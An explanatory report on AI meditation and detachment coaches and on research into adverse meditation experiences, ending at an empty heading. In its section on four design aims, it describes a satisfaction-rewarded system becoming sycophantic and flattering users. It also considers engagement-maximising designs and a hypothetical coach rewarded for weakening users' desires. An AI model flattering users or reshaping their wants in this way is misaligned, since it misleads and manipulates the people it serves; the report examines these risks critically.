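# Risks of AI systems that coach people toward detachment or meditative practice

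## What is an AI system that coaches detachment?

An AI system that coaches detachment guides people through meditation, or advises them on their state of mind, to help them hold thoughts, feelings and goals without clinging to them. Buddhist, Yogic and Stoic teachers recommended something like detachment, also called non-attachment, more than two thousand years ago. Meditation apps now play recorded lessons to millions of people, language models (AI systems that generate text) have begun to write such lessons, and people ask general chatbots for spiritual advice.

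An AI system that coaches detachment could harm people in two ways. Some people have distressing or impairing experiences when they meditate, whether or not meditation is the cause, and an app may have nobody on hand to notice. A system that succeeds in making someone want less could also remove desires that the person had good reason to keep. How serious each risk is depends on what the system asks people to do and what its makers count as success.

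### What the practices ask of a person

Dahl, Lutz and Davidson, in *Reconstructing and deconstructing the self* (2015), sorted styles of meditation into three families: attentional (such as mindfulness practice), constructive (such as compassion practice) and deconstructive (such as insight practice).

In mindfulness practice, a beginner sits still and focuses on something, usually the breath. When they notice that their mind has wandered, they bring it back. Most of the exercise is repeating this. Later they may stop focusing on the breath and observe whatever they experience, without clinging to what is pleasant or pushing away what isn't. *How mindfulness-based training improves stress-related health* (Puhlmann and Engert, 2025) describes two skills that this practice involves, monitoring the present moment and accepting what one finds there. One theory it reviews predicts that monitoring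 usually develops before acceptance, so a beginner may get better at noticing distress before getting better at bearing it.

Compassion practice works on feeling. The person brings someone to mind, often someone easy to love, silently wishes them free of suffering, and then tries to extend the wish to strangers and people they dislike. *Effectiveness of four deconstructive meditative practices on well-being and self-deconstruction* adopts a definition of compassion as a feeling that arises on witnessing suffering and motivates a desire to help. By that definition, the practice succeeds when it strengthens a person's desire to help, so "wanting less" is an odd summary of meditation's purpose.

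In insight practice, a person examines an experience while having it. Someone who is angry, for example, might ask where exactly the anger is, how long it lasts, what it is made of, and who is angry. According to *Knowing the Knowing*, the goal is direct insight into one's own experience, beyond simply staying aware of it. In Buddhism, the practitioner is supposed to see firsthand that everything, including the self, is impermanent, and that clinging to it therefore leads to suffering.

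### Detachment and equanimity

The Buddhist term closest to detachment here is *upekkha*, usually translated as equanimity. *Exploring tranquility* (Christoffersen, Škodlar and Henriksen, 2022) describes it as a calm and balanced state in which a person meets fortune and misfortune without craving or aversion. Buddhist tradition carefully distinguishes this state from indifference, although the two sound similar. *Upekkha* is one of four virtues, along with loving-kindness, compassion and joy in other people's happiness, and the Buddhist scholar Bhikkhu Bodhi holds that a person perfects it by practising the other three. An app that taught only equanimity would therefore leave out most of the training.

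Clinicians use related ideas without the religious frame. Acceptance and commitment therapy, a form of psychotherapy that borrows from mindfulness, teaches patients to step back from a thought such as "I'm a failure" and see it as a thought. The aim is to make such thoughts less believable, even if they keep coming. The commitment part of the therapy is work on changing what patients do. *Moving beyond Mindfulness* (Desbordes, Gard and colleagues, 2014) proposes a secular definition of equanimity as an even-minded state or tendency toward all experiences, regardless of where they come from.

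Researchers disagree about whether detachment involves wanting less. *Aspects of acceptance* (Mrazek, Dow and colleagues, 2024) defines non-attachment as reducing the intensity of one's personal preferences, both desires and aversions. *Empathy and nonattachment independently predict peer nominations of prosocial behavior of adolescents* (Sahdra, Ciarrochi and colleagues, 2015) defines it as a flexible way of relating to experiences without clinging to them or suppressing them. (Sahdra and colleagues avoid the word "detachment" because to them it suggests being cut off from one's own feelings.) Under the second definition, but not the first, a person can want something as much as ever and still be non-attached. Mrazek and colleagues ask how someone who had released all personal preferences would still be motivated to do anything. Contemplatives answer that wisdom, reason and concern for others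 take over. That may be right, but Mrazek and colleagues leave the question of which motivations persist or grow to further research.

### Craving, desire and preference

A finer vocabulary helps here, and Gloor (2017), in *Tranquilism*, supplies most of it. Consider an accountant who wants a promotion to manager.

She has a *preference* for the promotion, a standing disposition to choose the manager's job over her current one. She has it even when she is asleep or thinking about something else. On Tuesday evening the preference becomes active in her mind and moves her to update her CV and sign up for a course in tax law, which makes it a *desire*. On Wednesday she sits in a meeting led by the colleague who got the last opening. Her chest is tight, she keeps picturing herself at the head of the table, and she can hardly stand being where she is. She now has a *craving*, a felt need for the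 present experience to be different.

Gloor treats cravings as one kind of desire. Other desires rest on reflection about what would serve a person's goals, and the desire for the tax course is probably one of these. He also points out that a craving can end without being satisfied. If a colleague whispers a good joke and the accountant forgets about the head of the table, her craving is gone, as it would be if she had got the job, but her preference is unchanged.

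Gloor's own view is that an experience is as good as it can be for someone if and only if it contains no craving for change. That is a claim about experiences, and he allows that accomplishing one's life goals may matter as well. So even a philosopher who thinks craving is what makes suffering bad gives the accountant no reason, on that ground alone, to stop wanting the promotion. (Whether wanting less is good for a person is a separate and much more contested question.)

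A coach could therefore try to quiet an accountant's cravings and leave her ambition alone, or it could try to reduce the ambition. It may be hard to distinguish the two results with a questionnaire. For example, Mrazek and colleagues cite an item from existing scales about feeling less and less need to be a certain way. The accountant would agree with it whether she had become relaxed about her ambition or given it up.

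### Three kinds of system

A digital meditation programme delivers meditation training by app or website, usually through recordings and without a live teacher. Every app in the survey reported in *Engagement With Meditation Apps* (Adams, Davies and colleagues, 2026) ran without human support. The best-known examples are Headspace and Calm, which together hold 70% of the market for mental health apps, according to *Real-World Meditation App Engagement*. These programmes cover more than relaxation. The Healthy Minds Program, an app that researchers have used in several trials, has modules on awareness, connection, insight and purpose. The purpose module asks users to identify their values and act on them, which is closer to strengthening some desires than to weakening them.

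The ten most popular meditation apps have been downloaded over 300 million times, according to *Prevalence and Predictors of Self-Reported Adverse Experiences in Digital Meditation Training* (Beloborodova, Smith and colleagues, 2026). Bittel's *The Meditation App Revolution Is Here, And It's Backed By Science* gave the same figure in August 2025, so the true number is probably somewhat higher by now. Downloads overstate use, though. In *Situating Meditation Apps Within the Ecosystem of Meditation Practice*, a survey of US adults, 255 of the 434 people who had ever meditated had tried an app, but only 94 were using one weekly or daily.

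In a newer kind of system, a language model writes the guidance or adapts it to the user. *MindfulAgents* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents one such system. Meditation experts vet its templates, which fix the structure of a session and rule out harmful or misleading instructions. The system asks the user how they feel, how earlier sessions went and whether they have questions about technique, then generates a session from the templates and the answers. *Generative Multi-Sensory Meditation* (2025) describes a virtual-reality system in which the user supplies keywords, one model expands them into a prompt, and another refines the prompt for coherence and relevance. The system then produces the guidance from that prompt.

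Both of these are research systems. According to Wu and colleagues, commercial apps mostly use language models to direct people to existing recordings. Headspace's chatbot Ebb recommends items from the Headspace library, but it also talks with users about their thoughts and emotions and remembers earlier conversations. That makes it an AI wellbeing coach, a conversational system that advises a person on mental wellbeing and adapts its guidance to what the person says. *Real-World Use of a Mental Health AI Companion* (Callahan, 2026) reports that 393,969 people used Ebb between October 2024 and October 2025.

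People also consult general chatbots that weren't designed to teach meditation. *Need spiritual guidance?* (Bharath, 2026) describes a family in Chennai who lost a 27-year-old woman in a car crash. A high-profile guru told the grieving mother that this was the work of karma and a chance to connect with her inner nature. The family found this cruel and turned to ChatGPT, which they found easier to talk to because it didn't judge them. Gurus have noticed the demand. The Indian teacher Sadhguru has an app that answers questions from a database of his teachings, and the American self-help author Deepak Chopra has a "Digital Deepak". A free service called GitaGPT answers from the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture.

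A recording plays the same words to everyone, so its makers can pursue an aim only on average across listeners, by choosing which recordings to offer. A system that uses what the accountant says about her promotion, and stores it for the next week, can pursue an aim with her in particular.

### Four aims and one request

Suppose the firm has passed the accountant over again. She tells the system that she can't stop thinking about it and asks for a ten-minute meditation. The right response depends on what the system's makers reward, and they could reward at least four things.

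They might reward time spent in the app. The accountant then gets a pleasant session that is the first part of a 21-day series on disappointment at work, with a reminder set for the next day and a question at the end to keep her typing. App makers are under commercial pressure to do this. Bittel reports that 95% of people who download a meditation app have stopped using it after 30 days, and writes that the industry will have to find ways to keep them.

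If they reward user satisfaction, the system will probably agree that her manager was unfair, tell her how well she is coping, and offer something soothing. Such a system easily becomes sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with and flatter its user. Researchers in Bharath's article complain that AI spiritual advice often validates people where a good teacher would challenge them. But a challenge can also be badly wrong, as the Chennai family's experience shows.

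Headspace tracks repeat use and user ratings for Ebb. Callahan, who works for the company, reports that 50.8% of users of Ebb's newer version completed two sessions within seven days, and that 93.5% of rated conversations got a thumbs-up. These figures don't show that anyone trains Ebb to raise them, and Callahan criticises general-purpose models for maximising engagement.

A more medical aim would be to reduce symptoms. The system might ask the accountant how she has been sleeping and whether her mood has been low for weeks, offer a short practice with some trial evidence behind it, and suggest a therapist if things get worse. Its makers would judge it by questionnaire scores. Beloborodova and colleagues, for example, measured depression and anxiety before and after two weeks of app use, and counted a rise of three points on a standardised scale as worsening. Under this aim, whether she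 still wants to be a manager matters only if it affects her scores.

Finally, the makers might give the system a *desire-reducing objective*, which rewards it when its user has fewer or weaker desires. The system might try to weaken the accountant's craving by asking her to notice the tightness in her chest, stay with it, and let the urge to be elsewhere pass. Or it might try to weaken her preference for the promotion by inviting her to reflect that job titles don't last and that she was content before she started wanting this one. If the system then asks her to rate from one to ten how much she wants the promotion, either reply could lower her rating, so the rating wouldn't show whether her craving or her preference had weakened.

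Tools for measuring detachment already exist. *The neuroscience of highly stable, positive, and refined states of consciousness*, a study of advanced meditation, used an eight-item scale of non-attachment and a sixteen-item scale of equanimity, and a developer could turn either into a reward. No deployed product is known to pursue this objective. A guru chatbot may well recommend detachment because the texts it draws on do, but that is different from a system scored on whether its users end up wanting less. For now, such a coach is a design possibility that is worth examining before anyone builds one.

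An AI system that coaches detachment would go against prevailing commercial incentives. In *A Buddhist Perspective on AI*, Hershock (2025) argues that digital platforms that make money from attention reinforce craving and move people more quickly from one desire to the next. He might not welcome a system that did the opposite, because he worries more that algorithms can shape people's wants from the inside, and a coach rewarded for reducing desire would have that power too.

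## How often do people have bad experiences when they meditate?

A coach that teaches detachment will ask people to meditate, and some people who meditate become anxious, sleep badly or feel cut off from others. About a third of Americans who have ever meditated say it has given them a challenging, difficult or distressing experience. About one in ten say such an experience impaired their ability to function, and roughly one in a hundred say the impairment lasted a month or more. Published estimates of how many meditators have bad experiences range from 1% to nearly 80%, mostly because researchers asked different questions of different people.

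An *adverse experience* is a distressing or impairing experience that occurs in the context of meditation, whatever its cause. It is an *adverse effect* only if meditation caused it, and showing that requires comparing meditators with people who did not meditate. Beloborodova and colleagues draw this distinction, but many researchers use "adverse effect" for any distressing or impairing experience that a meditator blames on meditation, so their figures are for adverse experiences.

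### What people report

*The varieties of contemplative experience* (Lindahl, Fisher and colleagues, 2017) gives the fullest catalogue of difficulties with meditation. The researchers interviewed 60 Western Buddhists who had run into such difficulties, and sorted their answers into 59 types of experience, covering thinking, perception, emotion, the body, motivation, the sense of self and social life. Fear, anxiety, panic or paranoia was the most common, coming up in 82% of the interviews. Changes in sleep came up in 62%, depression or grief in 57%, and reliving traumatic memories in 43%.

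A quarter of the meditators lost the sense that they were the ones performing their own actions, and a quarter felt as if they no longer existed or might be invisible to other people. Clinicians would call much of this depersonalisation, a feeling of being detached from oneself. Eighteen percent stopped enjoying things or lost the motivation to pursue their goals, which is relevant to anyone building a system meant to make people want less. Seventeen percent reported suicidality, and 17% needed inpatient treatment.

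Some of the worst cases began pleasantly. Three quarters of the meditators reported bliss, euphoria or other good feelings. For some of them, these feelings escalated into something like mania or psychosis, and they often had to be hospitalized. An AI coach that judged its sessions by how good people felt afterwards would have counted the early stage of that escalation as a success.

These percentages describe bad cases but don't show how common they are, because Lindahl and colleagues looked for people with difficulties and excluded four who had none. The sample was also unusual in that 60% were meditation teachers and 43% had practised for more than 10,000 hours. Baer, Crane and colleagues (2019), in *Doing no harm in mindfulness-based programs*, add that none of the 60 participants had taken an evidence-based mindfulness course.

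Ordinary meditators report milder versions of many of the same problems. *Prevalence of meditation-related adverse effects in a population-based sample* (Goldberg, Lam and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 434 US adults who had meditated at least once. Anxiety was the most common complaint (27%), followed by reliving trauma (26%) and emotional sensitivity (23%). About a fifth had felt disconnected from everything, about a fifth had slept badly, and 16% had trouble enjoying things.

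That survey had no specific questions about psychosis or suicidality. *Adverse events in meditation practices and meditation-based therapies* (Farias, Maraldi and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 83 studies and found psychotic or delusional symptoms in ten of them and suicidal thoughts or behaviour in six. These are counts of studies, some of which describe only one or a few patients, so they can't be converted into a rate.

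### How long it lasts, and where the severe cases arise

Most adverse experiences seem to pass within a week, at least among people with modest amounts of practice. Among Goldberg and colleagues' respondents, 30% said their longest adverse experience lasted a few days to a week, but 10% reported one lasting at least a month, and 6.5% reported one lasting at least a year. Impairment was rarer and usually shorter. Of the 434 people, 46 reported any impairment, 26 reported more than a day of it, and five reported a month or more. But among Lindahl and colleagues' interviewees, the median duration of symptoms was one to three years.

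Many of the severe cases come from intensive retreats, where people may meditate for ten or more hours a day. In 72% of the cases that Lindahl and colleagues collected, the trouble began during or just after a retreat. Only 7% of Goldberg and colleagues' respondents had ever attended a multi-day retreat. This contrast probably exaggerates the danger of retreats somewhat, since committed Buddhists spend a lot of time on them. Lindahl and colleagues also describe a 1992 study of an intensive retreat, in which 63% of the meditators reported at least one adverse experience. For 7.4%, it was bad enough that they stopped meditating, and one person went to hospital with psychosis.

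A more recent survey points the same way. Van Dam, Targett and colleagues (2025), in *Incidence and Predictors of Meditation-Related Unusual Experiences and Adverse Effects*, questioned 886 US adults whom they chose to resemble the country's meditators. Those who had been on residential retreats were more likely to report an experience that impaired them, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Does Meditation Come With Side Effects?*

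Severe cases also occur in people who meditate daily outside retreats. A quarter of Lindahl and colleagues' interviewees were meditating for an hour a day or less when their difficulties began, and 12% were in their first ten days of practice. Only five of the 31 patients in the case reports that Farias and colleagues reviewed had been on a retreat. Having a human teacher doesn't reliably prevent trouble either, since three quarters of Lindahl's interviewees were working with one when their difficulties began.

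An app that offers ten-minute sessions is a long way from a retreat, so I'd

 expect its users to resemble Goldberg and colleagues' respondents more than Lindahl and colleagues' interviewees.

### Trials, interviews and surveys

Farias and colleagues pooled 57 studies and estimated that 8.3% of meditators have an adverse experience. The estimate was 3.7% in experimental studies, many of which tested meditation as a treatment, and 33.2% in observational studies. The overall figure averages the two, so it depends on how many studies of each kind the researchers found.

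Part of the gap comes from what trials record. Regulations in the US and the EU require trials to report only serious adverse events, meaning death, danger to life, hospitalisation, or significant disability, so a trial doesn't have to report a week of panic. Most of the randomised trials that found no adverse experiences didn't make clear whether they had looked for anything milder than serious events.

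Trials and observational studies also differ in setting. Trial participants usually take a structured course, while many people in the observational studies practised on their own, and 42% had been on retreats. *Adverse or therapeutic?*, a study of patients with bipolar disorder, suggests that structured courses might prevent some problems because sessions lengthen gradually and people discuss what they experience.

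*Defining and Measuring Meditation-Related Adverse Effects in Mindfulness-Based Programs* (Britton, Lindahl and colleagues, 2021) examined bad experiences much more thoroughly than most trials do. The study covered 96 people who had taken an eight-week course of mindfulness-based cognitive therapy, which combines meditation with methods from psychotherapy. An interviewer who had no part in the treatment asked whether each of 44 experiences had happened, whether it was linked to meditation, how long it lasted, how it felt and how it affected the person's life.

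Eighty-three percent of participants reported at least one side effect, 58% reported an unpleasant one, and 37% reported one that negatively affected their functioning. Between 6% and 14% had lasting bad effects. The lower figure is for impairment that lasted more than a month, according to Brown University's *Making mindfulness meditation more helpful* (2021). So a structured course with a teacher can also produce high figures if researchers ask enough questions.

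### One survey, two answers

In Goldberg and colleagues' survey of 434 people, the share who reported bad experiences depended on how they were asked. One general question was how often they had had "challenging, difficult, or distressing experiences as a result of my meditation practice". In response, 140 people (32.3%) gave an answer other than "never", and most of those answered "rarely". The same 434 people also completed a checklist of ten specific experiences, such as feeling anxious or having difficulty sleeping, with a space for others. On the checklist, 217 people (50.0%) reported at least one experience. So at least 77 people reported a specific experience but answered "never" to the general question.

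The checklist may help people remember. Suppose the accountant who wants a promotion slept badly for a week after she took up meditation. She answers "never" to a survey question about distressing experiences because it makes her think of panic attacks, but she remembers the bad week when she reaches a question about sleep. If most of the 77 were like her, 50% is closer to the truth.

But the checklist may also count experiences that weren't bad. It has no question about whether an experience was unwelcome, and someone who became more sensitive to sounds or emotions may have been happy about it. A longer list also gives people more chances to tick something by mistake. If 3% of people ticked each of ten items by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, about 26% of people would tick at least one. (Real mistakes would probably cluster in the same careless people, which would make the effect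 smaller.) On the other hand, the list's ten items are the experiences that were most strongly associated with impaired functioning in earlier interviews.

Van Dam and colleagues' results suggest that overcounting is a real problem. Their 886 respondents answered several sets of questions:

- 96.6% reported an unusual experience, which could be a pleasant one such as bliss.
- 78.3% reported at least one item on the Meditation-Related Adverse Effects Scale, a version of which Goldberg and colleagues had used.
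- 58.4% reported an adverse experience on a different, 30-item checklist that also asked whether each experience was positive or negative.
- 31.4% reported a challenging, difficult or distressing experience.
- 9.1% reported functional impairment.

These were all the same people, so differences between samples can't explain the spread. The results from the single question were almost the same in both surveys (32.3% and 31.4%), as were those from the question about impairment (10.6% and 9.1%), but the adverse effects scale produced figures of 50.0% and 78.3%. This consistency is a reason to put more weight on the narrower questions, although both surveys could have missed the same cases.

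Small changes in wording matter in other surveys too. Cebolla, Demarzo and colleagues (2017), in *Unwanted effects*, asked 342 meditators about unwanted or adverse reactions resulting from meditation, and 25.4% reported some. *Prevalence, predictors and types of unpleasant and adverse effects of meditation* asked 1,370 regular meditators about "particularly unpleasant" experiences, and 22% reported having had them. In a survey described in *Unpleasant meditation-related experiences in regular meditators* (Schlosser, Sparby and colleagues, 2019), 32% of 1,120 meditators had felt "disturbing feelings of fear, dread, or terror". It seems odd that such feelings should be more common than unwanted reactions. One possible explanation is that people were asked only whether the feelings had come during or just after meditation, so they didn't have to decide whether meditation was to blame.

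Reported rates also depend on the period a question covers. Goldberg and colleagues asked about a lifetime of meditation. Simonsson, Jiwani and colleagues (2026), in *Adverse Experiences in Brief Meditation Practices*, asked 5,049 US and British adults about a single five- or ten-minute task, which was a guided meditation for three quarters of them. Only 4.1% of the whole sample reported a distressing experience. Simonsson and colleagues had deliberately dropped the words "challenging" and "difficult", reasoning that learning the violin is both but nobody calls it an adverse experience.

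### Unpleasantness, distress, impairment and lasting harm

Much of the disagreement goes away if one asks separately how many people had an unpleasant experience, how many were distressed, how many were impaired and how many were impaired for long. The table below gives the best available figures. Except where it mentions a course, these are lifetime figures for US adults who have ever meditated.

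| Outcome | Best figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Any unpleasant experience | About 58% | Van Dam and colleagues; Britton and colleagues found the same share after a course |
| A challenging, difficult or distressing experience | 31–32% | Van Dam and colleagues; Goldberg and colleagues |
| Functional impairment | 9–11% | Van Dam and colleagues; Goldberg and colleagues |
| Impairment lasting a month or more | About 1%; about 6% after a course | Goldberg and colleagues; Britton and colleagues |

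The figure for distress is probably too high, since it includes experiences that were merely difficult. The figures for lasting impairment are the most important and the least certain. Goldberg and colleagues' 1.2% represents five people, which is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.7%. Britton and colleagues' 6% represents about six people.

The two figures also describe different groups. Goldberg and colleagues included anyone who had tried meditation at least once, whereas Britton and colleagues' participants wanted help with anxiety, depression or stress and had practised for eight weeks. If an AI coach attracts distressed people and keeps them practising, the rate among its users might be higher than 1%. Goldberg and colleagues also cite two small samples of people who had taken mindfulness courses, in which 2% to 7% said the course left them worse off than they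 would have been without it.

### Are the figures too low or too high?

Researchers who think the figures are too low point out that few studies have looked for bad experiences. Farias and colleagues cite one review in which only 36 of 231 trials reported on adverse events. Many trials wait for participants to volunteer their problems, and Lindahl and colleagues cite an estimate that this approach understates the rate more than twentyfold. Asking directly may also miss cases. When Britton and colleagues asked participants one open-ended question about bad experiences, the answers underestimated the rate by 70%, according to Brown University.

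People may keep quiet about bad experiences because they feel ashamed, or because they want to please a teacher who asks the whole class whether anyone had difficulties that week. Therapists sometimes treat a complaint as a sign that the therapy is working. In Harvard Gazette's *Meditation provides calming solace except when it doesn't* (2025), the researcher Matthew Sacchet describes clinicians who were unaware of negative experiences or didn't take them seriously.

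Some people may also not notice that anything is wrong. Britton and colleagues found that dissociation, or feeling disconnected or emotionally checked out, tended to predict more serious and lasting impairment. But it can come as a relief to someone with severe anxiety. This is a particular problem for a coach that teaches detachment. A user who reports that things no longer bother her could be making progress or dissociating, and a system that relied on her word might congratulate her in both cases.

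Sceptics reply that surveys rely on what people believe caused their troubles. Anxiety and bad sleep are common among people who have never meditated, and in several controlled comparisons meditators have fared no worse than others. The surveys also depend on memory. Goldberg and colleagues' respondents had first tried meditation an average of 14 years before the survey.

In Goldberg and colleagues' survey, 88% of those who reported a difficult experience were glad they had meditated, about the same as in the whole sample. This is decent evidence that most adverse experiences are tolerable, but weaker evidence about serious harm, because a few badly affected people would barely change the percentage, and because someone can be glad of a practice that also hurt them.

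The two sides are partly arguing about different numbers. The argument that bad experiences go undetected is strongest against the 3.7% figure from experiments, because researchers in many of those experiments hardly checked for them. Sceptics object most convincingly when checklist figures of 50% or more are read as rates of harm. The estimate that about a tenth of meditators have been impaired could be too high, because people may wrongly blame meditation, or too low, because they may not notice that they are dissociating.

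A study now under way should give better counts. *The Effectiveness and Exploratory Cost-Effectiveness of Regular Meditation* (Ofori Ward, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to follow 600 beginners for a year and ask them every month about adverse experiences, so they won't have to recall events from years earlier. By May 2026, 341 people had joined, and the researchers expect to publish in January 2028. The study has no control group that doesn't meditate, so it will be better at showing how often beginners have bad experiences than whether meditation causes them.

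## Does meditation cause these experiences, and who is most at risk?

Short recorded meditations, the kind most apps offer, probably cause only a small share of the bad experiences that people have during them. When researchers randomly assigned thousands of adults to meditate or use the internet for a few minutes, the two groups were about equally likely to report distress. That result doesn't extend to retreats, months of daily practice, or people with a history of psychosis. People who are already depressed, anxious or lonely report more adverse experiences, but it is much less clear whether meditation is riskier for them or they would have felt bad anyway.

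### Why a person's own explanation can't settle it

Suppose the accountant starts meditating in the same week that her firm passes her over for promotion. She sleeps badly and reports in a survey that meditation disturbed her sleep. She could be right, but the missed promotion alone might have kept her awake. Conversely, if she has slept badly for years, she may not notice that meditation has made her sleep slightly worse.

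To tell whether meditation causes these experiences, researchers need to know how often similar people have them without meditating. Meditation Research's *Can meditation lead to harm?* criticises Farias and colleagues for leaving this out of their estimate that 8.3% of meditators have an adverse experience. The estimate drew on a survey of people with HIV in which 63% of those who meditated reported side effects, including rashes and diarrhoea, as did 51% of those who didn't meditate, but it used only the 63%. It also used a rate of 4.6% from a trial of mindfulness-based cognitive therapy, even though the rate in the trial's control group was higher, at 6.4%.

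The oddest study in the estimate is a 1983 experiment with a rate of 96.7%. The experimenters admitted only people who felt tense for at least 40% of the day. Many of them grew more tense during a session of relaxation or mantra meditation, but they were generally less tense after the sessions than before.

Even with a comparison group, we can't tell whether meditation caused the 12-point gap among people with HIV or whether people with more side effects were more inclined to take up meditation. Random assignment solves this problem because it makes the groups alike on average before anyone meditates.

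### People who opened the app but barely meditated

Beloborodova and colleagues studied two samples of Healthy Minds Program users with raised anxiety or depression and little experience of meditation. In the first, 315 US undergraduates used the app for two weeks; 27.9% reported a challenging, difficult or distressing experience that they attributed to meditation, and 6.7% reported functional impairment. In the second, 396 US adults used it for four weeks; 10.1% reported a distressing experience, and about 3% reported impairment.

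The second figure is lower partly because the researchers dropped the words "challenging" and "difficult" from the question. The adults were also somewhat less anxious than the students to begin with. Most impairment was brief. Across both samples, eight of 711 people reported moderate or severe impairment, and four reported impairment lasting more than a week.

In the second sample, the researchers also compared people who had completed guided meditations with people who hadn't, and found no significant difference in adverse experiences or worsening symptoms. They concluded that meditation hadn't caused the experiences, but the comparison is too weak to support that.

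Only 47 of the 396 people were in the group that supposedly didn't meditate. If meditation doubled the rate of distressing experiences, we would expect two or three cases among the 47, compared with about five if it made no difference, and chance easily produces a gap that small. The specific experiences on the checklist were more common, with 42% of the sample ticking at least one item, but even there the difference between the groups is uncertain by about 15 percentage points in either direction.

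The 47 non-meditators had also selected themselves, and 31 of them had done a five-minute introductory meditation. Someone who panicked during that introduction and never meditated again would count as a non-meditator. The other 16 had only listened to the app's lessons. But the general question asked about distress that seemed to come from using the app, so someone upset by a lesson could correctly answer yes. Beloborodova and colleagues list the lack of a control group among their study's limitations and say it left them unable to test whether meditation was the cause.

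In the comparison, even people who had meditated for five minutes or not at all reported troubles as effects of meditation, so such reports alone don't show that meditation was the cause.

### Meditating compared with using the internet

Simonsson and colleagues ran a much better test. They randomly assigned 5,049 participants to spend five or ten minutes either listening to a mindfulness, self-compassion or gratitude recording from the Healthy Minds Program or using the internet as they normally would. They asked about distress, measured negative affect (unpleasant mood) before and after, and counted the participants whose mood had worsened by a clinically relevant amount.

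The table gives the results as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1 means the outcome was equally likely in both groups, and a higher number means it was more likely in the group named first. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Distressing experience | Increased negative affect |
|---|---|---|
| Meditation against internet use | 1.05 (0.76–1.47) | 0.63 (0.50–0.80) |
| Ten minutes against five, all groups together | 1.42 (1.07–1.89) | 1.00 (0.80–1.24) |

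About 4% of people reported distress, so the interval for the first comparison runs from roughly one fewer distressed person per 100 meditators to nearly two more. The trial therefore rules out a large effect on distress but not a small one. The three practices didn't differ significantly from one another.

Meditation looks better on mood, which worsened in about 6% of meditators and nearly 10% of internet users (odds ratio 0.63). But nobody recorded what the internet users were looking at. Some may have spent their ten minutes reading bad news, which could make meditation look better by comparison. The result is still relevant to someone who would otherwise be scrolling on their phone, but less relevant to someone who would otherwise have gone for a walk.

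Simonsson and colleagues suggest that longer sessions may cause more distress. The 1.42 doesn't show that longer *meditation* does, because it combines the meditators with the internet users. The researchers found no significant difference in the effect of length between the two groups, but that doesn't establish whether length had an effect among the internet users alone. One would also expect more reports of distress from longer sessions whatever people were doing, because ten minutes allows twice as much time for something distressing to happen as five.

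Session length seemed to affect mood differently in the two groups. Among internet users, the odds of a worse mood were lower after ten minutes than after five (odds ratio 0.69), while among meditators they were slightly higher (1.20). Neither change was statistically significant on its own, but the difference between them was. Meditation's advantage over the internet was therefore smaller in the longer sessions. Two session lengths are too few to show whether that advantage would disappear at 20 or 40 minutes.

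### Do meditators' symptoms get worse?

Other trials have followed people for weeks and compared them with a *waitlist control*, a group that gets the programme only after the study ends. Beloborodova and colleagues cite three such trials of digital training. Goldberg, Imhoff-Smith and colleagues studied 343 people (*Testing the Efficacy of a Multicomponent, Self-Guided, Smartphone-Based Meditation App*, 2020), another team studied 662 school employees, and Hirshberg, Davidson and colleagues studied 2,315 health workers in Mexico (*Digital Well-Being Training With Health Care Professionals*, 2025). In all three, depression or anxiety was less likely to worsen in people who got the training than in those on the waitlist.

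There is similar evidence for mindfulness-based stress reduction, a course with a live teacher. *Prevalence of harm in mindfulness-based stress reduction* (Hirshberg, Goldberg and colleagues, 2020) compared 118 people on waitlists with 156 who took the course in the same trials and 2,155 who took it at a community clinic. The course did not lead to more harm than waiting on any measure of psychological or physical symptoms, including anxiety, depression and paranoid thinking. On many measures, people in the community classes were less likely to get worse than people on waitlists.

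Van Dam and Galante (2020), in *Underestimating harm in mindfulness-based stress reduction*, objected to this comparison on several grounds:

- About 23% of the data from the community classes was missing, and people who have been harmed are less likely to fill in a final questionnaire.
- The people in the community classes had chosen and paid for the course, and they started out more distressed than the people in the trials, so the two groups weren't comparable.
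- Nobody followed participants after the course, although teachers encourage them to keep practising and to go on retreats.
- The waitlist may itself have done harm. People on it got considerably worse on a checklist of medical symptoms, perhaps because they expected to suffer from going without the course (a nocebo effect).

The last objection also applies to the three digital trials. If waiting makes people worse, a programme can look protective even if it protects no one. An *active control*, a group that gets another activity of similar length and appeal, would avoid this. Van Dam and Galante expect the course to help most people and don't think it is likely to be harmful, but they argue that the data can't support a claim of strong evidence against harm.

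Even a perfect trial of this kind would leave two gaps. First, a questionnaire at the end can miss distress along the way. In Beloborodova and colleagues' first sample, students whose anxiety improved reported slightly more frequent adverse experiences than the others. Second, a trial measures a net effect. Suppose 12 of 100 people would get worse on a waitlist. If an app prevents six of those cases and causes two new ones, eight people get worse, and the researchers correctly report that the app reduces the risk of worsening even though it harmed two people.

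### Pupils at risk in the MYRIAD trial

The best evidence that mindfulness training can make a vulnerable group worse comes from British schools. The MYRIAD trial, which included 8,376 pupils mostly aged 11 to 13, randomly assigned schools either to add a ten-lesson mindfulness course or to continue their usual lessons on social and emotional skills. On average, the course made no difference to pupils' wellbeing or risk of depression.

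In *School-based mindfulness training in early adolescence*, Montero-Marin, Allwood and colleagues (2022) then looked for groups of pupils who had fared differently, using a statistical model to sort pupils into low and high risk of mental health problems. High-risk pupils who took the course scored 1.40 points worse on a depression scale afterwards than high-risk pupils who didn't, and 1.47 points worse a year later. They also scored about one point worse on wellbeing both times.

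These differences are small. Depression scores across the whole sample had a standard deviation of about 10 points, so 1.47 points is about 0.15 standard deviations, and Montero-Marin and colleagues call the differences clinically irrelevant. They also ran many tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and report no more significant results than chance would produce. They still warn that the course may be unsuitable for pupils who already have symptoms.

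That warning seems reasonable as a precaution, though the trial hasn't established an adverse effect. If the effect is real, the lessons may have made troubled pupils more aware of upsetting thoughts without giving them enough help to cope. This fits the theory that people learn to monitor their experience before they learn to accept it. But most pupils hardly practised at home, so the trial provides little evidence about how a lot of meditation would affect them.

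*Longer term impact of universal school-based mindfulness training* (Jones, Ball and colleagues, 2026) followed the pupils for about two years and found that the small negative effects seen in the full sample after one year had disappeared. In the larger of the trial's two cohorts, pupils who had taken the course scored one point better on wellbeing, although the researchers reached only 42% of that cohort. They didn't analyse high-risk pupils separately, so the results don't show whether those pupils recovered.

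### How far the reassurance reaches

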